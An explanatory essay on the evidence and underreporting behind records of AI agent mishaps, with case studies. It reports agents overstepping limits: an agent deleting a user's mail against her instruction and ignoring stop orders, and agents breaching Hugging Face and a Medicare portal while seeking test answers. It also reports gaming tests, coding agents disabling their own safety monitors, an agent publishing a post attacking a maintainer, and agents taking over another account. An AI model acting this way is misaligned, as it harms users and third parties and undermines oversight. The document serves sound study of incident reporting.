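# Evidence quality and underreporting in the record of AI agent mishaps

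## What an agent mishap is and how it reaches the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a browser, an inbox or a payment account. If someone asks an agent to book a table for Friday, it may read her calendar, compare restaurants, fill in a booking form and write to her guests. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on its user's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the internet and connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp, and it acts without waiting for a prompt.

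An *agent mishap* is an event in which an agent's action harmed, or nearly harmed, someone's data, money, systems, reputation or safety against the wishes of the person it worked for or of a third party. For example, an agent told to remove duplicates from a photo folder causes a mishap if it also deletes the only copies of some wedding pictures. An agent that wipes an old laptop at its user's request does not, unless the laptop belongs to the user's employer and the employer did not want it wiped. A *near miss* is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not, as when an agent enters a transfer of 5,000 euros instead of 500 and the account holder happens to notice before the money leaves.

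A *report* is one source document about an event. The photo owner's complaint on a forum is a report, and so is a newspaper article that quotes it. An *incident record* is a database's single entry for the event, with both reports attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats the report as evidence and the record as the editors' own short account of the event. A second article about the lost photos, or a lawsuit over them, therefore adds a report but not a new record.

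### The OECD definitions and the cases that strain them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its definitions in May 2024 and applies them in a monitor of its own. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

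- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, to communities or to the environment

The companion term, *AI hazard*, covers anything of the same origin that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

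A robot arm breaking a worker's wrist clearly fits the list of harms, but lost data fits only if files count as property. The OECD monitor treated them as property when an agent deleted a user's emails. The explanation in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) cites harm to property and also "disruption of normal operations", although the definition mentions disruption only in connection with critical infrastructure.

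Other mishaps fit the OECD definition less well. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the volunteer maintainer turned it down, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Reputation is not on the OECD list of harms, so calling this an incident requires arguing that the post breached the maintainer's rights or harmed a community. Atherton and McGregor explicitly include reputational injury and financial loss among the harms their database accepts. *Scheming in the wild* also describes an agent that posed as a different AI model for seven hours, and another that lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. In both cases an agent deceived or defied the person in charge, but it is hard to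 identify a loss. The broader term "agent mishap" covers the Discord case only if the operator's loss of control over an account counts as harm to a system.

The OECD and the AI Incident Database classify near misses differently. The OECD scheme treats them as hazards, along with security holes that nobody has yet exploited. The database treats them as incidents and keeps a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur. Whether an event counts as a near miss in the database generally depends on whether someone or something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. By that reasoning, a bad deletion caught by an agent's built-in permission prompt would leave no record, although an engineer would want to know about it.

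### From event to count

Between a mishap and a number in a table lie several steps. The agent acts, something goes wrong, someone notices, someone tells the public, a collector picks the story up and an editor (or a program in an editor's place) accepts it. A short formula puts the steps in order:

expected recorded mishaps = A × m × n × d × c

Here A is the number of actions that agents take in some period, and m is the chance that an action sets off a mishap. A loop of two hundred deletions with one cause is one mishap, so m refers to the action that starts it. n is the chance that someone notices the mishap, d is the chance that a noticed mishap is made public, and c is the chance that a public mishap gets into a given collection. c depends on the collection as well as the event, because each collection searches in different places.

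To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose agents take 10 million actions in a year, with one mishap per 10,000 actions, or 1,000 mishaps. If people notice 60 per cent of them and publicly report 5 per cent of those, and a database accepts 20 per cent of the publicly reported ones, it gains 6 records that year. If it gains 12 the next year, agent use or the rate of mishaps may have doubled, users may have become more willing to post about mishaps, or the database may have added a second editor. Better noticing could explain only part of the rise, because even if people noticed every mishap (n = 1), the database would gain only 10 records with the other factors unchanged. Nobody can tell from the count alone which factor changed. The count can also stay flat while factors change, for example if agent use triples and the chance of a mishap falls to a third of its previous level.

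Since n, d and c cannot exceed 1, six true and distinct records mean at least six mishaps. *Underreporting* is the gap between the mishaps that happened and those on record. Its expected size is A × m × (1 − n × d × c), or 994 of the 1,000 mishaps in the invented year. *Selection bias* is a separate problem that arises when n × d × c differs between kinds of mishap. If the product were the same for every kind, the six records would be a small but fair sample of the thousand. In practice, a wiped company database is far easier to notice than a misfiled invoice and makes a better story, so the mix of mishaps on record differs from the mix that happened.

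Real counts are ambiguous in the same way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that their monthly count rose almost fivefold over five months. They write that the models may have become more prone to misbehave (m in the formula), agents may have been used more (A), or such behaviour may have drawn more attention (mainly d). Editors' choices can likewise change c. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that a cluster of new records from Kosovo resulted from his decision to work backward through the local press, and he warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

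### The main collections

Most of the material in the following sections comes from five collections. The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors write one record per event and attach published sources to it. It records allegations of harm and does not judge every factual claim. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens. The Agent Incident Registry collects incidents that involve agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps its own catalogue. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, where Shaffer Shane and colleagues work, has assembled posts from X (formerly Twitter) in which users show screenshots or transcripts of AI systems apparently acting against instructions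 or concealing what they did.

### The Summer Yue inbox case

One mishap from February 2026 passed through three of these collections, and its path is unusually easy to follow. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems act as people intend. For weeks she had let the agent OpenClaw sort a small "toy" inbox. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts, quoted in Willison 2026), and the agent began to clear out her mail.

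Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the mechanism. An agent works within a context window, a limited session memory that holds the conversation and all the data the agent is handling. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. Yue had given her instruction in the ordinary chat, so compression could blur or drop it, and the agent carried on with the main task without it.

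Yue noticed the problem quickly because the agent sent its commands to a chat she was reading on her phone. In the screenshot that Willison describes, she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, and by 6:03 she has sent three orders to stop. The agent continued, so she ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it, and ended the processes there. If the agent had removed twenty old messages overnight instead, she might not have noticed for months, or at all.

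Yue also disclosed the mishap herself. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and the ID of Yue's post, visible in the copy that ForkLog embedded, gives a time of about 7:26 pm on 22 February in California (23 February UTC). If the clock in the screenshot showed California time on the same evening, she posted about 80 minutes after her last order to stop. Many people would have kept quiet about what Yue herself called a "rookie mistake", but she did not, and her job made it news. By 5 March the post had close to 10 million views, as Ahmed (2026) noted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and a speaker had mentioned it on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. If an office worker with forty followers had lost the same emails and posted the same screenshots, journalists might not have picked up the story, and the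 OECD monitor, which draws on news outlets, would then have had nothing to collect.

The collectors recorded the case at very different speeds. The OECD monitor's entry is dated 23 February, and its software normally processes events one to four days after they happen. The X study gathered posts up to 12 March, so it must have captured Yue's within 17 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case first among their examples of misalignment and leave out her name, but they print the post's number, which matches the one in ForkLog's copy. The AI Incident Database was last. Its editors created *Incident 1542* (2026) on 18 June, 115 days after the incident date they assigned, and attached one report, a Business Insider article. On 11 August Atherton listed it in the roundup for May to July, as one of 148 new records and one of 11 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse.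 A chart of agent mishaps by date of entry would place this February event in June.

Yue's case may also have entered the OECD monitor twice. A second entry, the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), dates from 28 February and combines deleted emails and hard drive data with an unrelated security flaw. Its summary doesn't name a user, so the overlap is a guess. It is a reasonable guess because the monitor adds articles to an existing event for only four days, and the OECD cautions that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event.

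Accounts differ on how much mail Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's title says the agent "reportedly" tried to delete emails. The first OECD entry puts the loss at hundreds, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent deleted or archived hundreds. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* has "entire inbox" in the headline and "hundreds of emails" in the summary, and the speaker in Barcelona also said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The screenshot gives little support to the claim that the entire inbox was deleted. One command in it is to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on a list of messages to keep, and others also concern old mail. Archived messages still exist, and trashed ones may be recoverable. The difference affects classification, because under the OECD definitions a completed loss is an incident and an attempt is at most a hazard, while either would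 qualify for the AI Incident Database.

These entries don't corroborate one another, because the press coverage and the three collections all go back to Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. It found it odd that she never sent the single word "stop", which another user said would have halted the agent.

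## Checking a user's post about an agent mishap

When PC Gamer questioned Summer Yue's story, its doubt was whether the event had happened at all. A typical post about an agent mishap makes four claims, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another:

1. The event happened.
2. An agent did it, rather than a person or an ordinary program.
3. Nobody instructed the agent to do it.
4. The harm was as described.

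Suppose a student posts that an agent deleted her thesis. Her backup software may have overwritten the file, in which case the loss is real but the agent didn't cause it. The agent may have deleted it after she approved a list of files without reading the list. Or the agent may have deleted it on its own, but she can still recover it from the trash folder.

A user can order the exact act, approve it when the agent proposes it, or make it likely by giving a broad order or writing the agent's personality. Even a direct order, such as one to smear a stranger, can lead to a mishap, since harm to third parties counts. Atherton and McGregor would call that misuse, and they use "failure" for a system that acts contrary to its intended task. To learn how agents behave when left alone, a reader therefore needs to answer the third question, which is usually the hardest.

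### What each form of evidence can settle

| Evidence | Event happened | Agent did it | Nobody instructed it | Harm as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | On the user's word | On the user's word | On the user's word | On the user's word |
| Screenshot | Likely, if genuine | Likely, if genuine | Only for the visible part | Seldom |
| Shared conversation link | Yes, for the conversation itself | Yes, for the chatbot's replies | Only for the visible part | Seldom |
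| Repository history | Yes, for changes and comments in it | No, it identifies an account | No | Yes, for damage to the code |
| Full activity log | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes every instruction | In part |

A claim without evidence can be honest and still wrong about the cause, since a user who comes back to an empty folder usually hasn't seen what emptied it. A screenshot adds the wording of an exchange, but anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because the user chooses where it begins. If it leaves out the agent's offer to delete old files and the user's "yes", the deletion looks unprompted. Screenshots are still useful because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, they can capture an agent at work outside any chatbot conversation, and users often post them with an explanation of what was happening.

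A shared conversation link opens a page where a chatbot company shows a user's conversation to anyone who visits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who scored posts from X automatically, write that such links "cannot be doctored or faked" and count them as highly reliable evidence. That is largely right about the text, because the page sits on the company's servers and a user can't rewrite the replies with an image editor.

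A shared link to a conversation is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than of why it wrote it. Many chatbots accept custom instructions, which a user sets once and which then apply to every conversation. A user could use them to tell the chatbot to play a rogue assistant that hides its mistakes, then open a new conversation, ask whether it has deleted his notes, and share the reply. The link would be genuine, but readers would see no sign of the set-up unless the company also displays custom instructions on shared pages. Steering in earlier conversations can have the same effect if the chatbot carries over memories from them. The user may also have asked the question thirty times and shared the one striking answer. And even if the link proves that the chatbot wrote that it had wiped a disk, the disk may be intact.

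A repository history is the record of changes that programmers keep alongside their code, often with a public discussion of each change. It is strong evidence about the code, but it ties each action only to an account, which a person, a script or an agent may be using. Git, the program that usually keeps the record, also lets whoever makes a change set its author name and date. Times that the hosting site assigns to comments are harder to manipulate.

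A full activity log comes closest to answering all four questions because it records the agent's instructions as well as its actions. But the operator or the company normally holds the log and can cut or edit it before anyone else sees it. A log may also contain the agent's own explanation of its conduct, which is more model output rather than independent evidence. Logs also can't be used to trace harm very far beyond the agent's tools. A log may show that an email went out, but not that the recipient lost a job over it.

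### What "reportedly" means in the AI Incident Database

Editors of the AI Incident Database seldom have such a log. Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, ranks the sources they can use as the baseline report, the first source that establishes a new record. Atherton and McGregor give this order of preference:

1. a primary public document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure
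2. an independent report with clear sourcing and enough detail
3. a specialised or local source with facts that no other source has
4. a firsthand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it

For many agent mishaps, a user's post is the only source, because no court or regulator investigates a lost folder on a home computer. Screenshots and reposts are not recommended as evidence when nobody can trace their origin.

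The ranking helps an editor choose a source, but a high rank doesn't make the source's claims true. The database records allegations without judging each one, and its titles are worded to reflect that. When a record rests on a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit, the guide calls for "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". If a company admits the event, or a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors state that part directly. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged".

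"Reportedly" in a title means that a source makes the claim and the editors have not confirmed it. The word doesn't indicate how likely the claim is, so a reader has to open the attached reports to tell a well-documented event from a poorly documented one.

Under the guide, an editor should call a system an agent only when the evidence shows it took consequential action over several steps, using tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools or a product's marketing is not enough.

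### The matplotlib case

The agent that attacked a maintainer of matplotlib left an unusually full public record. On 10 February 2026 its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to replace one numerical function with a faster equivalent in selected places. The opening text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited a benchmark in which the running time fell from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. According to Willison, who described the exchange on 12 February, the account responded with a link to a blog post that denounced Shambaugh's "prejudice".

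Those traces establish that the event happened, but not that software wrote the post, so Shambaugh looked for a pattern in the account's activity. In the series of blog posts that begins with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data from GitHub. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh made the data public, so others can check the pattern.

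A person could hardly have kept that up without sleep. Shambaugh adds that the account published back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words, with research into his background and obvious factual errors, faster than anyone could have written them by hand. These facts and the writing style are good evidence that an agent wrote and published the text. But someone could still have sent the agent an order during the eighth hour, which would have taken a few seconds and left no trace on GitHub.

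The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's own files. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog often and manage its own reminders. When it asked about comments on its work, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking.

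The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not", since the surrounding text describes very little guidance. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats the same statement, so it isn't independent evidence for the denial.

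The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent itself can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to defend free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh notes that the agent's blog carried a matching copy, apart from some missing lines at the end, and he treats the match as support for the operator's account. This support is weak because the operator could also post to the blog and so controlled both copies. The operator also couldn't say when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added, or whether the agent had added them.

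In Shambaugh's judgement, there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. He also sets out the evidence against the explanation he favours. The operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down any involvement, and may have wanted attention. The agent contradicted itself. In a comment Shambaugh quotes, it wrote that its operator had told it after the attack not to waste tokens on arguments, but it also said that it had deployed itself. The operator remembers only telling it to act more professionally.

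The missing evidence is the operator's messages to the agent, the model's outputs during those first eight hours, and the earlier versions of SOUL.md. Without them, the agent's autonomy is probable but unproven. Even if the operator's account is accurate, the agent's independence was limited, because a human had told it to blog about its work and to answer critics without asking.

It is also less certain that the post did harm than that it was published. In an early follow-up, Shambaugh estimated from his own reading, not a survey, that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. A few days later he wrote that his effort to get his own version out had worked, for now. The evidence supports a public attempt to damage his reputation, with some success among strangers, but no lasting loss has been documented.

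Press coverage of the case did need correcting. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. He noticed them himself and guessed that an AI tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks automated readers, and had made up plausible sentences instead. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), of 15 February, confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the article's removal to 15 February as well. That looks too late, because a reader's comment under Shambaugh's follow-up quotes an Ars staff member who announced on Friday 13 February that the site had already pulled the story.

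Readers could misread the retraction. In a shorter notice, which the AI Incident Database has on file, the only explanation is that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked Ars to give the specific reason so that readers wouldn't think the facts of the wider story were wrong. The correction concerned invented quotations and did not change the account of the pull request and the blog post.

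*Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database illustrates these points. Its title uses the words "Allegedly Published", although the agent's publication of the post is one of the better-supported facts in the case. The description attributes the word "autonomous" to Shambaugh, which is the more important caution. Of the six attached reports, four are Shambaugh's own blog posts, one is the Ars retraction, and one is an article from The Register. Under the guide's ranking, an independent news report such as the Ars article normally comes before a firsthand post, but here the firsthand account was more accurate. The editors gave the invented quotations a separate record, Incident 1392.

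### Viral posts on Moltbook

Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study to support his 5 per cent estimate of the chance that the agent was a human impostor. He says the study estimated that 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. The study doesn't claim that, although the doubts about Moltbook were well founded.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, at least in principle, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness, founding a religion and looking for ways to talk in private. Fortune (2026) reported that one researcher had traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The third screenshot therefore fails the first question, whether anything happened. The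 other two posts may have existed, but the account owners had a product to sell, so readers cannot treat them as unprompted agent behaviour.

Humans could easily pose as agents on Moltbook. In another article, Fortune reported that the security company Wiz had found about 17,000 humans behind the site's 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no check to tell an AI from a simple script. According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, Gal Nagli of Wiz also explained that anyone with an API key (a password that lets a program use a site) could post text directly. A human could therefore write a message that appeared under an agent's name.

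Some of the debunking was also overstated. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) said MIT Technology Review had found that humans wrote the viral posts. But the magazine passage quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) credits "many people" with that observation and applies it to "a lot of" the viral comments. The passage also describes posts that bots did write as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set up and prompted the bots.

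The Tsinghua study tried to separate the two kinds of activity by their timing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, starts from the fact that OpenClaw agents wake on a regular "heartbeat", typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should then post at fairly even intervals, while a human who prompts it at odd moments breaks the rhythm. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation:

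coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

Li classifies accounts by how regularly they post, dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. He classes a value below 0.5 as autonomous and a value above 1 as human-influenced. Intervals of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours give a value far below 0.5, while intervals of 0.1, 0.1 and 11.8 hours have the same mean but give a value above 1. Li classed 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. He also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

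The 54.8 per cent is a share of accounts, not of activity. It was calculated only from accounts that had posted enough to be included, which were fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 in Li's data. "Human-influenced" also covers a real agent whose owner tells it to post at that moment, which is very different from a person posing as an agent.

Irregular timing may not reveal a human at all. Li expected it to be associated with two other signs of human influence, promotional or task-like wording and the profile of the account's owner, but neither association was statistically significant. He concludes that the signs capture different dimensions of human involvement, but this also means that the other two don't corroborate his timing measure. His main validation is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the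 restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but an attentive owner may still leave the writing to the agent.

Other data point the opposite way. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts on Moltbook. Their median gap between actions was under four minutes, often under one, so the study interprets the same irregularity as a sign of automation. The two measures are not identical, because this study counts comments as well as posts and Li leaves comments out, but bursts of activity can clearly come from software.

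*Autoreflection* (2026) reports that eudaemon_0, a prominent Moltbook account, produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly a fifth of its comments came less than a second after the previous one, and some pairs of comments with more than 500 characters each arrived milliseconds apart. No human types that fast, though a human could have told the software what to write about. Moltbook once suspended the account for failing a test meant to prove it was an AI, and later reinstated it.

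Later researchers have mostly left open whether agents or humans wrote the posts they study. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of its material may come from humans imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) does not check whether the accounts were non-human, and limits its findings to text that looks agent-written.

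## What company statements establish and what they leave out

In the matplotlib case, the operator's messages to the agent would probably show whether anyone ordered the attack, but only the operator has them. Companies that run agents hold similar records on a much larger scale. A *developer* builds a model or an agent, and a *deployer* puts it to work. OpenAI is both when it tests its own agents. Developers and deployers usually hold the activity logs, while outsiders see only what an agent did to their own systems.

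In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an intruder. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but couldn't tell which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Hugging Face had good records of its own servers, but OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning.

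Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. But the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared three disclosures from that summer, writes that Anthropic's models breached three organisations and that none of them had detected it. Those breaches would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

A company that holds the only log of an incident has reasons not to share it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Australia's government set up a taskforce after learning that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. One of the taskforce's jobs was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI also had business to protect, since it is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild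 trust*.

A company can have honest reasons to delay disclosing an incident. It needs time to find out what happened, and it should let the affected party close a security hole before describing it in public. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering the Medicare breach and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts". A company that was only waiting for a better time to release the news could give the same explanation, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

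Companies that sell agents also have a commercial reason to blame the user. If one engineer's settings caused the harm, other customers can check their own settings and keep using the agent, whereas they all run the same risk if the agent's judgement caused it.

### Admissions and assertions

A company's statement is most reliable when it admits something that damages the company. OpenAI had little to gain from falsely claiming that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so its admission is good evidence that they did. Most statements also include claims about the cause, the scope and the absence of other cases, and these usually rest on records that only the company can read.

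Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes an email from OpenAI to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The email admits that an OpenAI model got into a server without an account, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. It also says "our review found no evidence" that the model had seen patient records or personal information. How reliable that second claim is depends on whether OpenAI's logs were complete and how well the reviewers searched them.

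Eight days later, a briefing for the responsible minister said "there is currently no evidence" that anyone had accessed such records. The briefing doesn't limit the claim to OpenAI's review, although Services Australia was still checking its own logs that day to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. It may already have had partial results, but a journalist who saw both documents could easily mistake them for two independent findings.

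Statements about cause can also change as more evidence comes out. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had entered Hugging Face to find answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored the test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found that an edit to the published accounts had already softened the wording about answer keys, and that OpenAI had added that its agents used four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that dated corrections are a sign of healthy reporting because they preserve what each organisation knew at the time. An incident record written in July will still give the old motive unless an editor updates it.

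OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July it described a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. In August it described an internal-only research model "comparable in scale" to Sol. Only the July wording suggests that OpenAI planned to release the model. METR repeats OpenAI's statement that the model was not meant for production, but did not investigate whether it might have contributed to later products, for instance by generating their training data.

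In August, OpenAI also made earlier incidents public. It wrote in its technical report that agents had found unexpected ways to communicate with each other in May and had caused an outage in early July by compromising a shared software store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

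A company's admission covers only the events it names. Outside researchers found that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were involved. The researchers later added ten more websites to their report. By then a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, much of this lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but mostly couldn't tell which company ran the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the wiki, which leaves open whether its agents used the other sites.

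### How long disclosure took in 2026

The table lists when each event happened, when the organisation running the agent found out, and who told the public first. The dates for Hugging Face come from Dubach's summary of the company's own timeline, and the dates for Anthropic come from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The table also includes, for comparison, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which the law firm describes.

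Two cases arose in ordinary use. One was an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in mid-December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In the other, agents on two coding jobs inside OpenAI interfered with the company's monitoring, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*.

Google's case is the least documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article, reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April.

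| Agent and affected party | Setting | Event | Operator knew | First public disclosure | Delay after event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | Test | 11–13 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| AISI's agent, an open-source project | Test | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI, 4 August | 10 days |
| OpenAI's coding agents, OpenAI itself | Ordinary use inside the company | 3 and 6 October | No date given | OpenAI, 20 October | 17 and 14 days |
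| Amazon's coding agent, an AWS service | Ordinary use inside the company | Mid-December 2025 | Presumably at once | Financial Times, 20 February | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | Test | From April | Between 21 and 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | Test | 18 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, late September | About 14 weeks |
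| Google's Gemini, three companies | Test | May | No date given | Unclear; in the press by late September | Under 5 months |
| OpenAI's agents, German wiki | Test or training | No date given | No date given | Outside researchers, by mid-September | Unknown |

In the Medicare case, up to 55 days passed before OpenAI found the breach, and at least 29 more before it told Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. According to Information Age, the news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email arrived, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". This suggests that an affected party can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet.

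OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports that he also said the company had treated the breach as a technical matter. That would explain the choice of inbox, since a technical team would report a security hole through the usual channel.

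Long delays before discovery are common because companies often don't look until another case prompts them. Anthropic searched 141,006 past evaluation runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar review of past evaluation and training runs. Most of the cases in the table come from tests, which may be partly because the companies chose to search these runs, where they couldn't find cases such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

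OpenAI has since set itself targets of six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and began to introduce a new process for reporting safety issues internally. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) explains that these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework.

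The report on the coding jobs came out on the twelfth weekday after the first job. But a deadline doesn't help until someone knows about the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not find or disclose two further incidents, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened.

### The dispute over the AWS outage

The AWS case is a dispute over cause. In mid-December 2025, a service that customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times, relying on four unnamed people, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro resolve a problem without intervention. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* summarises the report as saying that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The original article, *Tech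 giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also cites three employees as saying that an earlier outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon replied within a day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

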